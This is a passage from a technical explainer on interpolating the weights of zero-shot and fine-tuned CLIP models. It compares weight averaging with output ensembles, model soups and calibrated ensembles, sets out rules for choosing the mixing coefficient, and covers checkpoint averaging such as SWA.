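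This picture fits WiSE-FT less well. The zero-shot model's error on ImageNet is much higher than the fine-tuned model's, so it is not a second solution on the far side of the same basin. The line between them might still pass near the centre, but there is no particular reason to expect the halfway point to be there. The conjecture is also hard to test from accuracy alone, because all of these explanations are consistent with accuracy rising and then falling along the line.

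Ramé and colleagues object to the related idea that averaging works because it finds flat regions of the loss. Flatness on the training data does not limit how much the loss can change when the data change. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains for flatness directly, also does worse under distribution shift than weight averaging, and combining the two helps on ordinary test data but not under shift. This is evidence against flatness as a full explanation, but not necessarily against centrality, since a point could be central without being in an especially flat region.

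### What is left when every layer changes

Interpolation improves on the better endpoint by much more when every layer is fine-tuned than when only the last layer is. The table compares the two cases for ViT-B/16, using the accuracies that Wortsman and colleagues report and the best α for each test set.

| Test set | Final layer only (points) | All layers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.1 | +1.3 |
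| ImageNet-V2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-R | +0.8 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet Sketch | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| ObjectNet | +1.7 | +4.7 |
| ImageNet-A | +1.8 | +4.8 |

Choosing α on the test set slightly inflates the accuracies in both columns, but it can't explain the difference between them. Wortsman and colleagues measured the complementary margins in the left column's setting, where interpolation exactly averages the two models' scores. In the right column, the fine-tuned model can learn new features throughout the network. Its errors may therefore differ more from the zero-shot model's, and it has more opportunity to fit noise, so averaging has more to correct. Both could plausibly explain the larger gains, but we can't distinguish these explanations from the accuracies alone.

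The theories also become less exact when every layer changes. Hao and colleagues analyse a linear model, Lin and colleagues analyse a simplified network with one layer of selectable features, and Ramé and colleagues put the effect of non-linearity into a remainder term whose size they don't calculate for CLIP. Averaging the weights of all layers could improve the features themselves, adding a benefit beyond that of averaging the two models' predictions. Separating that effect from ordinary complementarity requires comparing the interpolated model with the averaged outputs of the same two endpoints.

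## How does averaging weights differ from averaging predictions?

An older way to combine two classifiers is to run both on every image and average their class scores. Such an output ensemble computes

(1 − α)f(x, θ0) + αf(x, θ1),

where f(x, θ) stands for the scores that a network with weights θ gives to image x. Weight interpolation instead computes f(x, (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1). If an output ensemble of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models were as accurate as the interpolated model, complementary predictions would be enough to explain the gains from interpolation. In experiments on CLIP this is nearly the case. Averaging predictions achieves most of the gain under distribution shift, and averaging weights usually achieves slightly more at half the running cost.

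### When the two averages agree

When fine-tuning changes only the final layer, the two methods are identical, because the scores g(x)ᵀW are linear in W. This identity applies to logits, not to probabilities. Averaging logits amounts to taking the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities and rescaling, so a class that either model has almost ruled out does badly. Averaging the probabilities themselves is more forgiving, as a made-up example shows:

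| | Lemon | Orange | Lime |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Second model | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.36 | 0.295 | 0.345 |
| Geometric mean, before rescaling | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Averaging the probabilities gives "lemon", while averaging the logits gives "orange". The choice seems to matter little in practice. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only CLIP's final layer, averaging probabilities performed about as well as averaging weights.

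When fine-tuning changes every layer, the two methods agree only approximately. Near θ0, a first-order expansion approximates the network's output by

f(θ) ≈ f(θ0) + ∇f(θ0)ᵀ(θ − θ0),

where ∇f(θ0) lists how quickly the output changes with each weight. The interpolated weights differ from θ0 by α(θ1 − θ0), so

f((1 − α)θ0 + αθ1) ≈ f(θ0) + α∇f(θ0)ᵀ(θ1 − θ0).

The same expansion at θ1 gives ∇f(θ0)ᵀ(θ1 − θ0) ≈ f(θ1) − f(θ0). Substituting this into the line above gives

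f((1 − α)θ0 + αθ1) ≈ (1 − α)f(θ0) + αf(θ1),

which is the output ensemble. If the expansion is exact at every point between θ0 and θ1, so is the equality.

The small network f(x) = abx shows how closely averaging weights can approximate averaging predictions. Let x = 1, and let fine-tuning move the weights (a, b) from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1). Averaging the weights gives (1.05, 1.05) and an output of 1.1025. The original and fine-tuned outputs are 1 and 1.21, which average to 1.105. The difference is only 0.0025, but it grows with the square of the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. If fine-tuning had moved them to (1.2, 1.2), averaging the weights would give 1.21 and averaging the outputs would give 1.22, a difference four times as large.

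An output ensemble can work even when its members are in different loss basins. For example, it gives the correct answer for the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where averaging the weights gives zero.

It is hard to predict how closely a fine-tuned CLIP model follows the linear approximation. Wortsman and colleagues cite evidence that the approximation improves late in training, a phase that resembles fine-tuning, but they also observed that averaging weights and averaging predictions differed in practice.

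### Which average has the lower loss?

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, estimated how this difference affects the classification loss. A model soup is one network whose weights are the average of several fine-tuned runs. For a soup of two models, they derived

L_soup − L_ens ≈ ½α(1 − α) · ( −d²L_soup/dα² + β² · E_x Var_Y[Δf_Y(x)] ).

L_soup is the loss after averaging the weights, and L_ens is the loss after averaging the logits. Δf_Y(x) is the difference between the two models' logits for class Y on image x. The variance is taken over classes, each weighted by the probability that the soup gives it, and E_x averages the result over images. The constant β rescales the logits so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy. A negative result favours the soup over the ensemble.

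The first term in the large brackets depends on how the loss curves between the two models. If the loss curves upwards like a bowl, this term is negative and favours the soup. If the loss bulges upwards instead, the term favours the ensemble.

The second term is never negative, so it can only favour the ensemble. It is small when the two models produce similar logits or when the soup is confident. With two classes, the variance is p(1 − p)d², where p is the soup's probability for one class and d is the difference between the two models' logit gaps (one class's logit minus the other's). For d = 2, the variance is 1 when the soup gives both classes equal probability (p = 0.5), but only 0.04 when p = 0.99.

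If the logits changed exactly linearly between the two models, the soup and the ensemble would be the same classifier, and the two terms would cancel. A bowl-shaped loss therefore makes the soup better only if it curves upwards more than it would with linear logits.

The researchers tested the formula on CLIP models fine-tuned with different learning rates, data augmentation and random seeds. Once they excluded models trained at the high learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the true differences in loss and error, and usually had the same sign as the difference in loss. They had not expected the approximation to be close for the excluded models, whose weights end up far from the pretrained ones. These tests used pairs of fine-tuned models, so they don't establish how accurate the formula is between a zero-shot model and a fine-tuned one.

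The soup and the ensemble were both most accurate at moderate learning rates. They were about equally accurate when both models in a pair were trained with small learning rates, but the ensemble was more accurate at high ones.

### The same two endpoints, averaged both ways

*Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (Zhu, Cui and Zhang, 2024) compares the two methods on zero-shot CLIP and its fine-tuned version. Its output ensemble averages probabilities.

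| Model | ImageNet (%) | Five shifts (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 63.3 | 48.5 | 69.3 |
| ViT-B/32, fine-tuned | 76.2 | 44.2 | 57.1 |
| ViT-B/32, outputs averaged | 77.3 | 50.0 | 68.4 |
| ViT-B/32, weights averaged | 77.9 | 50.5 | 66.4 |
| ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.4 | 77.6 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 81.3 | 53.7 | 65.6 |
| ViT-B/16, outputs averaged | 82.2 | 60.2 | 76.7 |
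| ViT-B/16, weights averaged | 82.5 | 60.6 | 75.1 |

Under distribution shift, averaging the outputs of the pretrained and fine-tuned models gives more than 90% of the improvement that averaging their weights gives. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from the two models making complementary predictions, and any benefit from better features inside the averaged network is small. On ImageNet-R, averaging the outputs is better than averaging the weights by 1.6 to 2 points.

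The table gives only one point on each trade-off curve, so it can't show which curve is higher. In the original ViT-B/16 experiments, interpolation started from a fine-tuned model with almost the same accuracy. At α = 0.6, it reached 82.4% on ImageNet and 61.9% under distribution shift, the latter 1.3 points higher than the weight average in the table. A different mixing coefficient might have improved the output ensemble too.

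### Ensembles of many fine-tuned runs

*Model soups* includes similar comparisons for many fine-tuned models, without the zero-shot model. Averaging outputs was more accurate than averaging weights on ImageNet but less accurate under shift. An output ensemble of all 72 runs of CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 81.19% on ImageNet and 50.77% under shift, while a soup of all 72 scored 79.97% and 51.45%. A greedy ensemble, which adds runs one at a time according to accuracy on held-out ImageNet images, scored 81.90% and 49.44%, compared with 81.03% and 50.75% for the greedy soup.

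The results were similar under shift for ViT-G, a much larger network pretrained on labelled photographs. Its greedy ensemble scored 90.93% on ImageNet and 84.33% under shift, while its greedy soup scored 90.94% and 85.02%. The soup's advantage was statistically significant on every shifted test set except ImageNet-V2.

It is not obvious from the loss formula why soups should do better under shift. Networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar images, which would increase the variance term and favour the ensemble. The curvature term may grow even more, which would favour the soup. Accuracy can also change differently from the loss, and the formula describes only the loss.

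### Ensembles with unrelated networks

Output ensembles can also combine networks that have no common starting point. Wortsman and colleagues used this to test whether a zero-shot model can help models that were not fine-tuned from it. They averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of two EfficientNets, image classifiers with a different architecture that other researchers had trained separately using the Noisy Student method. They report gains of 13.6 and 6.9 points over the EfficientNets alone under distribution shift, with no loss on ImageNet.

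| Share of the EfficientNet in the average | B6, ImageNet (%) | B6, five shifts (%) | L2, ImageNet (%) | L2, five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (EfficientNet alone) | 86.5 | 62.3 | 88.3 | 71.5 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 72.9 | 88.6 | 76.5 |
| 0.5 | 86.2 | 75.9 | 87.4 | 78.8 |
| 0.4 | 84.3 | 75.8 | 85.2 | 78.3 |

The claim of no loss does not quite hold with equal shares, where the smaller network (B6) gains the full 13.6 points under distribution shift but loses 0.3 on ImageNet. At a share of 0.75, both networks improve on ImageNet and gain 10.6 and 5.0 points under shift.

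Zero-shot CLIP alone averages 73.4% under shift, so part of the improvement comes from adding a model that is better on these images. But with equal shares, both ensembles also beat CLIP, by 2.5 and 5.4 points, so the benefit of combining complementary models doesn't depend on shared weights. With shared weights, though, a single network can provide this benefit. B6 is about as accurate on ImageNet as the fine-tuned CLIP model, but its equal-share ensemble with CLIP does slightly worse on both measures than the CLIP model with weights halfway between zero-shot and fine-tuned (86.8% and 76.9%).

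### Running cost

An output ensemble of k networks of the same size needs about k times the computation and memory of one network, so the ensemble of 72 runs needs 72 passes for every image, while a soup of the same runs needs one. Models that differ only in the final layer are an exception because they can share the image encoder, so a second set of scores takes very little extra computation.

Comparing many mixing coefficients takes less compute with an output ensemble than with weight interpolation. Once each model has run on the test images and its outputs are stored, one can compute the ensemble's accuracy at any α from those outputs. With weight interpolation, each new α creates a different network, which has to process all the images. After α is chosen, however, the ensemble has to run two networks on every new image instead of one.

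Distillation, which trains one network to imitate the outputs of another, could in principle compress an ensemble into a single network, but it requires more training. Weight interpolation produces a single network without that extra training.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is correct on 70% of the images for which it gives its prediction a probability of 0.7. Output ensembles tend to improve calibration. *Model soups* compares a soup and an ensemble of 20 runs that differ only in random seed, and finds that the soup doesn't improve calibration in the same way.

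If the logits were linear in the weights between these runs, the soup and the ensemble would give every image the same probabilities and would be equally well calibrated. Models with similar accuracy can still differ in confidence. Someone who uses the probabilities, for example to decide which images a person should check, may have a reason to use the ensemble despite the extra compute.

Calibration also affects how well an ensemble works, since an overconfident model can dominate the average. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, proposed correcting this before averaging. They combine a standard model, which is better on the reference distribution, with a robust one, which is better under shift:

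1. Divide each model's logits by a constant T, its temperature. A larger T makes the model less confident without changing its predictions.
2. Choose T separately for each model so that its average confidence on held-out reference data equals its accuracy there.
3. Average the two models' probabilities with equal weight.

The method needs no data from the shifted distribution. Kumar and colleagues tested it on 11 natural shifts, including sketches, satellite images and wildlife photographs. For the ImageNet shifts, the robust model was zero-shot CLIP and the standard model was fine-tuned.

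| Model | Reference accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 |

They justify the method with a result from probability theory. Suppose that both models are calibrated, that all classes are equally common, and that, given the true class, one model's output contains no information about the other's. Then

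P(class | both outputs) ∝ P(class | first output) · P(class | second output).

Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding logits, so under these assumptions no way of combining the two outputs has a lower error than adding their logits. For example, if one model gives "lemon" 80% and "orange" 20%, and the other gives them 40% and 60%, the products are 0.32 and 0.12, and the combined probability of "lemon" is 0.32/0.44, or about 73%. The independence assumption is doubtful for zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP, because they share all of their pretraining and probably misclassify many of the same images.

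Models calibrated on reference data don't stay calibrated under shift. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 1.6 percentage points on reference data to 11.3 under shift for the standard models, and from 2.3 to 6.8 for the robust ones. The standard model was sometimes more confident than the robust model but less accurate. The ensemble still worked on the natural shifts, and Kumar and colleagues prove that it should beat both models in simplified cases where the misleading cues disappear or all cues weaken equally.

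The calibrated ensemble is not expected to beat the robust model when a misleading cue reverses. In one dataset, for example, waterbirds mostly appear against water during training, but the hard test images show them against land. On three datasets of this kind, the ensemble scored between the standard and the robust model. Including these three brings its average accuracy under distribution shift to 74.7%, practically the same as the robust models' 74.6%.

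Over all 14 datasets, averaging predictions without calibration gave 73.1% accuracy under shift. Choosing the ensemble weights to maximise reference accuracy did worse still, at 72.1%, with similar accuracy on the reference data. Calibration helps but isn't always necessary. Wortsman and colleagues found that output ensembles of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP could ease the trade-off between reference and shifted accuracy without calibration.

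One can make the same correction before averaging weights, because dividing the final matrix W by T divides every logit by T. Wortsman and colleagues did this for the zero-shot ALIGN model, choosing T on ImageNet's training images.

### A different mix for each image

Weight interpolation uses the same α for every image. An output ensemble can change the mix for each image, relying more on whichever model is more likely to be right. Zhu and colleagues developed a way to do this because no fixed α was best for both ImageNet and shifted data. Their ViT-B/16 ensemble was most accurate on ImageNet at α = 0.5 and under shift at α = 0.3. Compared with the best α for each, using 0.5 lowered accuracy under shift by 1.6 points, and using 0.3 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.6 points.

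Their method, variance reduction fine-tuning, starts with the training images that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the zero-shot model gets wrong. It stores the fine-tuned model's embeddings of these images. For a new image x, it measures the distance d(x) from the image's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour in the stored set, and gives the fine-tuned model's probabilities the weight

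ω(x) = 1 / (1 + exp((d(x) − a)/b)).

The zero-shot model's probabilities receive the remaining weight, 1 − ω(x). With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, the fine-tuned model gets a weight of 0.73 for an image at distance 0.9 and 0.38 for one at distance 1.8. The rule makes sense because the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell steadily relative to the zero-shot model's as distance increased.

The name comes from applying the earlier calculation for two models with unrelated errors to a single image. If the errors have variance v0 for the zero-shot model and v1 for the fine-tuned one, the average has the smallest error variance at ω = v0/(v0 + v1), so the less reliable model should count for less. These variances are unknown for a new image, and distance is only a proxy for them. The formula for ω(x) is therefore a reasonable guess that fits the observed trend but does not follow from the calculation.

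The method raised accuracy under shift from the 50.5% of the weight average in the earlier table to 52.0% for ViT-B/32, and from 60.6% to 61.8% for ViT-B/16. Its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower, at 77.6% and 82.3%. The method also requires running both networks and searching the stored embeddings for every image.

For ViT-B/16, ordinary interpolation at α = 0.6 had already done as well in the original experiments. But someone choosing α from the ImageNet results would pick a value between 0.65 and 0.75, and accuracy under shift falls from 61.4% to 59.8% over that range. Zhu and colleagues set a and b using only held-out data from the reference distribution, so their method's main advantage may be that it makes a good mix easier to find.

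## How can the mixing coefficient be chosen without data from the shifted distribution?

Choosing α is easy with labelled images like those the model will be used on. One averages the weights at several values of α, measures the accuracy of each resulting network and keeps the most accurate. But people who fine-tune a model often have only held-out data from the reference distribution, and tuning α on those data tends to give values that are too high.

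For the large CLIP model, ViT-L/14@336, ImageNet accuracy peaks at 87.1% for α from 0.60 to 0.70. Over that range, mean accuracy on the five shifts falls from 76.0% to 74.9%. The mean peaks at 77.4% at α = 0.35, where ImageNet accuracy is 85.7%. Compared with α = 0.35, choosing α by ImageNet accuracy alone therefore raises ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points and lowers mean accuracy under shift by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Mean accuracy under shift is still far higher than the fine-tuned model's 68.6%.

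Wortsman and colleagues report accuracy at mixing coefficients spaced 0.05 apart for six models fine-tuned end to end, and all six show the same pattern. In the table, BASIC-M is a smaller version of BASIC-L, and ViT-H is the model pretrained on labelled photographs without captions.

| Model | Best α for ImageNet | Five shifts at that α (%) | Five shifts at their own best α (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
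| CLIP ViT-L/14@336 | 0.60–0.70 | 76.0–74.9 | 77.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.65–0.75 | 61.4–59.8 | 63.5 |
| ALIGN | 0.90–0.95 | 76.2–75.6 | 78.4 |
| ViT-H | 0.90–1.00 | 71.2–69.8 | 72.5 |
| BASIC-M | 0.75–1.00 | 76.1–73.2 | 77.4 |
| BASIC-L | 0.50–0.80 | 83.4–80.4 | 85.0 |

Choosing the mixing coefficient α by ImageNet accuracy lowers accuracy under distribution shift by 1.3 to 4.6 points. For ViT-H and BASIC-M, the fine-tuned model (α = 1) ties for the best ImageNet accuracy, so someone who looked only at ImageNet could conclude that interpolation doesn't help.

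*DaWin* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar loss of accuracy with a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32. Choosing α on held-out ImageNet data gave a mean accuracy of 51.0% on the five shifted sets, while using the test labels to choose the best α for each set separately gave 55.0%.

Lowering α from the ImageNet peak, towards the zero-shot model, reduces ImageNet accuracy only slightly at first because the curve is flat there, and it raises accuracy under shift. For the large CLIP model, lowering α from 0.65 to 0.45 reduces ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points and raises accuracy under shift by 1.7 points.

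### The default of 0.5

Wortsman and colleagues suggest a default α of 0.5. For their two main CLIP models, the best single α would have improved mean accuracy under shift by at most half a percentage point over this default, whether they fine-tuned the whole network or only its final layer. The difference was larger on some individual test sets, reaching 2.4 points on ImageNet-A with ViT-B/16. Using a fixed default also avoids the risk of tuning α on the wrong data.

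The default of α = 0.5 works less well for some of the other models. It leaves BASIC-L slightly less accurate under shift than the zero-shot model, and 2.6 points less accurate on ImageNet Sketch. BASIC-L does best at α between 0.10 and 0.20. ViT-H does better with a larger α than the default. At α = 0.70 it scores 84.7% on ImageNet and 72.5% under shift, compared with 82.9% and 72.1% at α = 0.5.

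The formula given earlier for averaging the predictions of two unlike models suggests why. With mean squared errors E0 and E1 and a mean product of errors C, the averaged error is lowest at

α = (E0 − C) / (E0 + E1 − 2C),

provided that C is smaller than both E0 and E1. This equals 0.5 exactly when the two models have the same error. If the zero-shot model is better, the best α is below 0.5, and if the fine-tuned model is better, it is above. The formula describes squared error and averaged predictions, not the accuracy of averaged weights, but the six models follow the same order:

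| Model | Zero-shot, five shifts (%) | Fine-tuned, five shifts (%) | Change (points) | Best α for the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC-L | 84.1 | 76.3 | −7.8 | 0.10–0.20 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336 | 73.3 | 68.6 | −4.7 | 0.35 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 58.1 | 53.8 | −4.3 | 0.40 |
| BASIC-M | 74.5 | 73.2 | −1.3 | 0.45 |
| ALIGN | 74.6 | 75.0 | +0.4 | 0.45–0.55 |
| ViT-H | 65.3 | 69.8 | +4.5 | 0.60–0.70 |

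The default of 0.5 is therefore reasonable if one expects the two models to be about equally accurate on the new data. If there is good reason to expect one of them to be much better, it makes sense to move α towards that model.

The amount of fine-tuning data matters for the same reason. In the earlier single-weight example, the pretrained value had a squared error of 4 and the two errors were unrelated. If the fine-tuned value has a squared error of 16/n after training on n images per class, the best α is 4/(4 + 16/n), which is 0.2 with one image per class, 0.5 with four and 0.8 with sixteen. The few-shot experiments with CLIP showed the same trend, although they measured accuracy only on reference data. With very few images, an α of 0.5 may give too much weight to a classifier that has barely learned the task.

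### Accepting a small loss on the reference data

Moving the mixing coefficient slightly back from the value that maximizes ImageNet accuracy lowers that accuracy very little, so one can decide in advance how much of it to give up. Wortsman and colleagues considered losses of 0, 0.1 and 1 percentage point relative to the fine-tuned model. When they changed only the final layer, interpolation within these limits improved accuracy under shift for CLIP models of very different sizes.

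They used the limits to report results, but a limit can also be used to choose α, by taking the smallest value whose reference accuracy is at most one point below the fine-tuned model's. The table shows the results of applying this rule to their accuracies for models fine-tuned end to end.

| Model | α = 0.5, ImageNet (%) | α = 0.5, five shifts (%) | α from the one-point rule | Rule, ImageNet (%) | Rule, five shifts (%) |
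|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 0.40 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| ALIGN | 86.3 | 78.4 | 0.65 | 87.5 | 78.0 |
| ViT-H | 82.9 | 72.1 | 0.70 | 84.7 | 72.5 |
| BASIC-M | 85.6 | 77.3 | 0.40 | 85.2 | 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 87.9 | 83.4 | 0.10 | 86.9 | 85.0 |

Without using shifted data, the rule comes within 0.4 points of the best possible accuracy under shift for every model. It also avoids the default's failure on BASIC-L and its large ImageNet losses on ALIGN and ViT-H. It would probably have helped on iWildCam too, where α = 0.5 lost far more than one point on the reference data in the 2026 experiments.

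The evidence for the rule is limited to six models and one group of shifts, and one point may not be the right limit for other tasks. The rule assumes that moving towards the pretrained model helps enough under shift to justify losing the full point of accuracy on the reference data. This assumption fails on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet. There the rule gives ViT-B/16 an accuracy of 72.1%, while α = 0.70 gives 73.2%. The rule also needs a fairly large held-out set, because a few hundred images are too few to reliably detect a one-point loss.

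### Choosing α on a different shift

One could also choose α on labelled data from another shift and hope that the same value suits the new one. One can test this with the ViT-B/16 results of Wortsman and colleagues by picking the best α for one of the five shifted sets and checking its mean accuracy on the other four.

With ImageNet Sketch or ObjectNet as the proxy, the best α is 0.40, which gives accuracy within 0.1 points of the best single α for the other four sets. With ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A, the best α is slightly lower, and accuracy falls 0.3 to 1.3 points short. ImageNet-V2 is a bad proxy because its best α, 0.70, gives 57.5% on the other four sets, about 4 points below the best single α and 3 points below the default of 0.5.

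A proxy dataset is useful only if fine-tuning affects performance on it in roughly the same way as on the shifted data. Performance on a second sample of ordinary photographs, for example, is a poor guide to performance on drawings. The easiest way to make a proxy is to corrupt reference images, such as by blurring them. But Taori and colleagues found that robustness to such corruptions was only weakly related to robustness on ImageNet-V2, so there is no strong reason to trust this kind of proxy for natural shifts.

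Agreement between models can be measured using only unlabeled images from the new source. When two classifiers disagree on an image, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of the images, their error rates must add up to at least 30%. Disagreement can therefore be a sign that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't show which model is wrong, and the choice of α depends on that.

One could instead take models from two separate fine-tuning runs, interpolate each with the same pretrained model, and look for the α at which the two resulting models agree most. Any rule based on agreement would need a correction, because at α = 0 both are the pretrained model and agree on every image, however inaccurate that model is.

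### Setting α from the test images

Oh and colleagues developed DaWin to set a separate α for each image, using how certain the two models are about it. Zhu and colleagues had varied the mix of two models' outputs in a similar way, but DaWin varies the mix of their weights. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of a model's class probabilities,

H = −Σ p ln p,

which is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and largest when it gives all classes the same probability. With H0 for the zero-shot model and H1 for the fine-tuned one, the coefficient is

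α(x) = exp(−H1) / (exp(−H0) + exp(−H1)) = 1 / (1 + exp(H1 − H0)).

If the two models' entropies are equal, α is 0.5. If the zero-shot model's entropy is 0.5 and the fine-tuned model's is 1.5, α is 0.27, so the mixed network is closer to the zero-shot model, whose predictions are more certain.

Building a new network for every image would be very slow, so DaWin sorts the images into two to five groups with similar coefficients and builds one network for each group. Each image must still pass through both original models before the mixed one, so running DaWin takes more compute than ordinary interpolation. The table gives mean accuracy on the five ImageNet shifts.

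| Method | ViT-B/32 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) | ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 48.5 | 57.7 | 70.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 47.1 | 56.3 | 70.6 |
| One α, chosen on ImageNet | 51.0 | 64.2 | 73.2 |
| Whichever original model has lower entropy on the image | 52.9 | 64.9 | 74.7 |
| DaWin | 54.4 | 66.9 | 76.0 |

DaWin gains about 3 points over a single α chosen on ImageNet and loses at most 0.4 points on ImageNet itself. Avoiding an α that is too high could explain part of the gain, but not all of it, because DaWin also achieved a better trade-off than any fixed α from 0.1 to 0.9. For ViT-B/32, however, the best constant α for each test set, chosen with the labels, did slightly better than DaWin (55.0%). When Oh and colleagues used the correct labels to set α for each image, accuracy rose to 60.6%, so a better measure of which model to trust could still improve accuracy substantially.

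The method assumes that the more certain model is more likely to be right. Oh and colleagues found that entropy correlated strongly with the loss computed from the true labels, except on images that both models got wrong. The assumption is weakest when a model is overconfident, as Lin and colleagues found the fine-tuned CLIP model to be on ImageNet-A. DaWin calibrates both models on held-out reference data, but they may not stay calibrated when the distribution shifts.

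DaWin's default version also assumes that all the test images are available at once. It uses them to form the groups and adjusts the coefficients by an offset for each test set. This works for sorting a large archive of similar images. With a camera that sends one picture at a time, DaWin would have to use groups formed from earlier pictures, which may not fit once conditions change.

*Robust Fine-Tuning and Adaptation of Zero-Shot Models via Adaptive Weight-Space Ensembling* (Döbler, Feil and colleagues, 2024) also uses entropy, but to search for the best current α while the model is running. Its method, AdaWiSE, looks for the α that minimises the entropy of the interpolated model's predictions. It needs few trials because it uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new value to try based on the results so far.

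Low entropy doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a network can confidently answer "lemon" for every image and almost always be wrong. This risk is probably smaller for AdaWiSE than for methods that minimise entropy by changing all the weights, because AdaWiSE can only choose a point on the line between two working models. It could still choose a point near the fine-tuned model if that model is confidently wrong.

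### Choosing α on the test benchmarks

Many reported results use a value of α that nobody could have known in advance. Wortsman and colleagues report results for α = 0.5 and for an "optimal α" that they choose separately for each column of their table. For the large CLIP model, the optimal-α row shows 87.1% on ImageNet and 77.4% under shift, but no single network achieves both. Although they label the row clearly and recommend 0.5, readers who attribute both figures to one model will overestimate its performance.

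Xue and Xu (2026), in *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2*, chose the mixing coefficient α for their final model using the same benchmarks on which they report results. They fine-tuned SigLIP2 on a fashion catalogue to find product photographs that match a text search. They tried ten values of α and chose 0.4 because it gave the largest minimum lead over two rival models across all their benchmarks. They argue that the risk of overfitting is minimal because both endpoints are fixed and α is a single number.

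This is largely right as far as chance is concerned. Suppose ten settings of α each have a true accuracy of 50% and are tested on 2,000 queries. If their results were independent, the highest of the ten scores would exceed 50% by about 1.7 points on average. But neighbouring values of α give similar answers. If any two settings differed in correctness on only 10% of the queries, the excess would be about 0.8 points.

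An error of that size could not explain the model's lead on the researchers' own catalogue, where it finds the right product among its first ten results for 73.8% of short queries, compared with 67.5% for the best rival. But on Fashion200k, their main test of generalisation, the model leads by only 0.003 (0.286 against 0.283). That is about a seventh of the 0.022 gap between two other models on this benchmark, which Xue and Xu warn is small compared with the noise in its relevance judgements.

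The choice of α also bears directly on their main claim that the model leads on every benchmark, because they chose α to maximize the smallest lead. They also set the strength of a training penalty partly by its effect on the shifted benchmarks.

A better defence is that every α from 0.3 to 0.6 beats all the competing methods. This range includes 0.5, which they could have fixed before running any test. The result therefore depends less on the choice of α, though the lead on Fashion200k is no more certain.

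Choosing α on the shifted test set gives an unfair advantage even without overfitting, because the best α depends on how the pretrained and fine-tuned models compare on that particular kind of data, which a user facing a new shift doesn't know. Oh and colleagues found a 4-point difference between choosing α on ImageNet and choosing it on each shifted set, and this difference would probably remain even with a million test images. Choosing α on half of a benchmark and reporting results on the other half removes the effect of chance but keeps this advantage. To measure the performance a user would get, one has to fix α before looking at any labelled data from the shift.

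## How is interpolation related to averaging checkpoints along one training run?

WiSE-FT averages the weights from the start and the end of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also produces thousands of sets of weights in between, and researchers averaged such checkpoints long before WiSE-FT. One common kind of running average is also an interpolation with the pretrained weights if it starts at them. Other checkpoint averages leave out the pretrained model and mainly remove noise from training.

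### Averaging away the noise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so every step is partly random. Once the weights are near a minimum, they keep jumping around it unless the learning rate shrinks. Averaging the weights from many steps cancels most of these jumps. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the idea to work by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990.

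Suppose a network has one weight w and the loss w²/2, so the best value is 0. The gradient is w, and each batch adds random noise with variance 1 to it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight ends up fluctuating around 0, typically 0.23 away. Its average over 1,000 steps is typically only about 0.03 away. Lowering the learning rate would also keep the weight closer to 0, and *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* suggests that averaging may substitute for lowering it.

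The benefit grows with the number of weights. If each of a million weights is off from its best value by a random amount of typical size s, the network is almost always about 1,000 times s from the minimum. More training at the same learning rate moves the network around at that distance without bringing it closer. The average of 20 independent checkpoints is about 220 times s from the minimum.

Polyak and Juditsky proved in 1992 that averaging gives the best possible convergence rate for a stochastic gradient method. Their proof requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

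### Stochastic weight averaging

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, adapted this idea to neural networks. Their method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), has four steps:

1. Train the network normally for all or most of the usual time.
2. Continue with a learning rate that stays fairly high, or one that repeatedly falls and jumps back up.
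3. Add the current weights w to the average after each pass over the data, or at the lowest point of each learning-rate cycle. If the average already contains n sets of weights, replace it with (n · average + w)/(n + 1).
4. If the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics recorded during training, run the averaged network over the training data once to record new statistics.

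The high learning rate keeps the checkpoints different enough for averaging to be useful. The table compares accuracy (%) on CIFAR-100 after training for the same length of time, and after training 50% longer with SWA.

| Network | Ordinary training | SWA, same length | SWA, 1.5 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72.55 | 73.91 | 74.27 |
| ResNet-164 | 78.49 | 79.77 | 80.35 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 80.82 | 81.46 | 82.15 |

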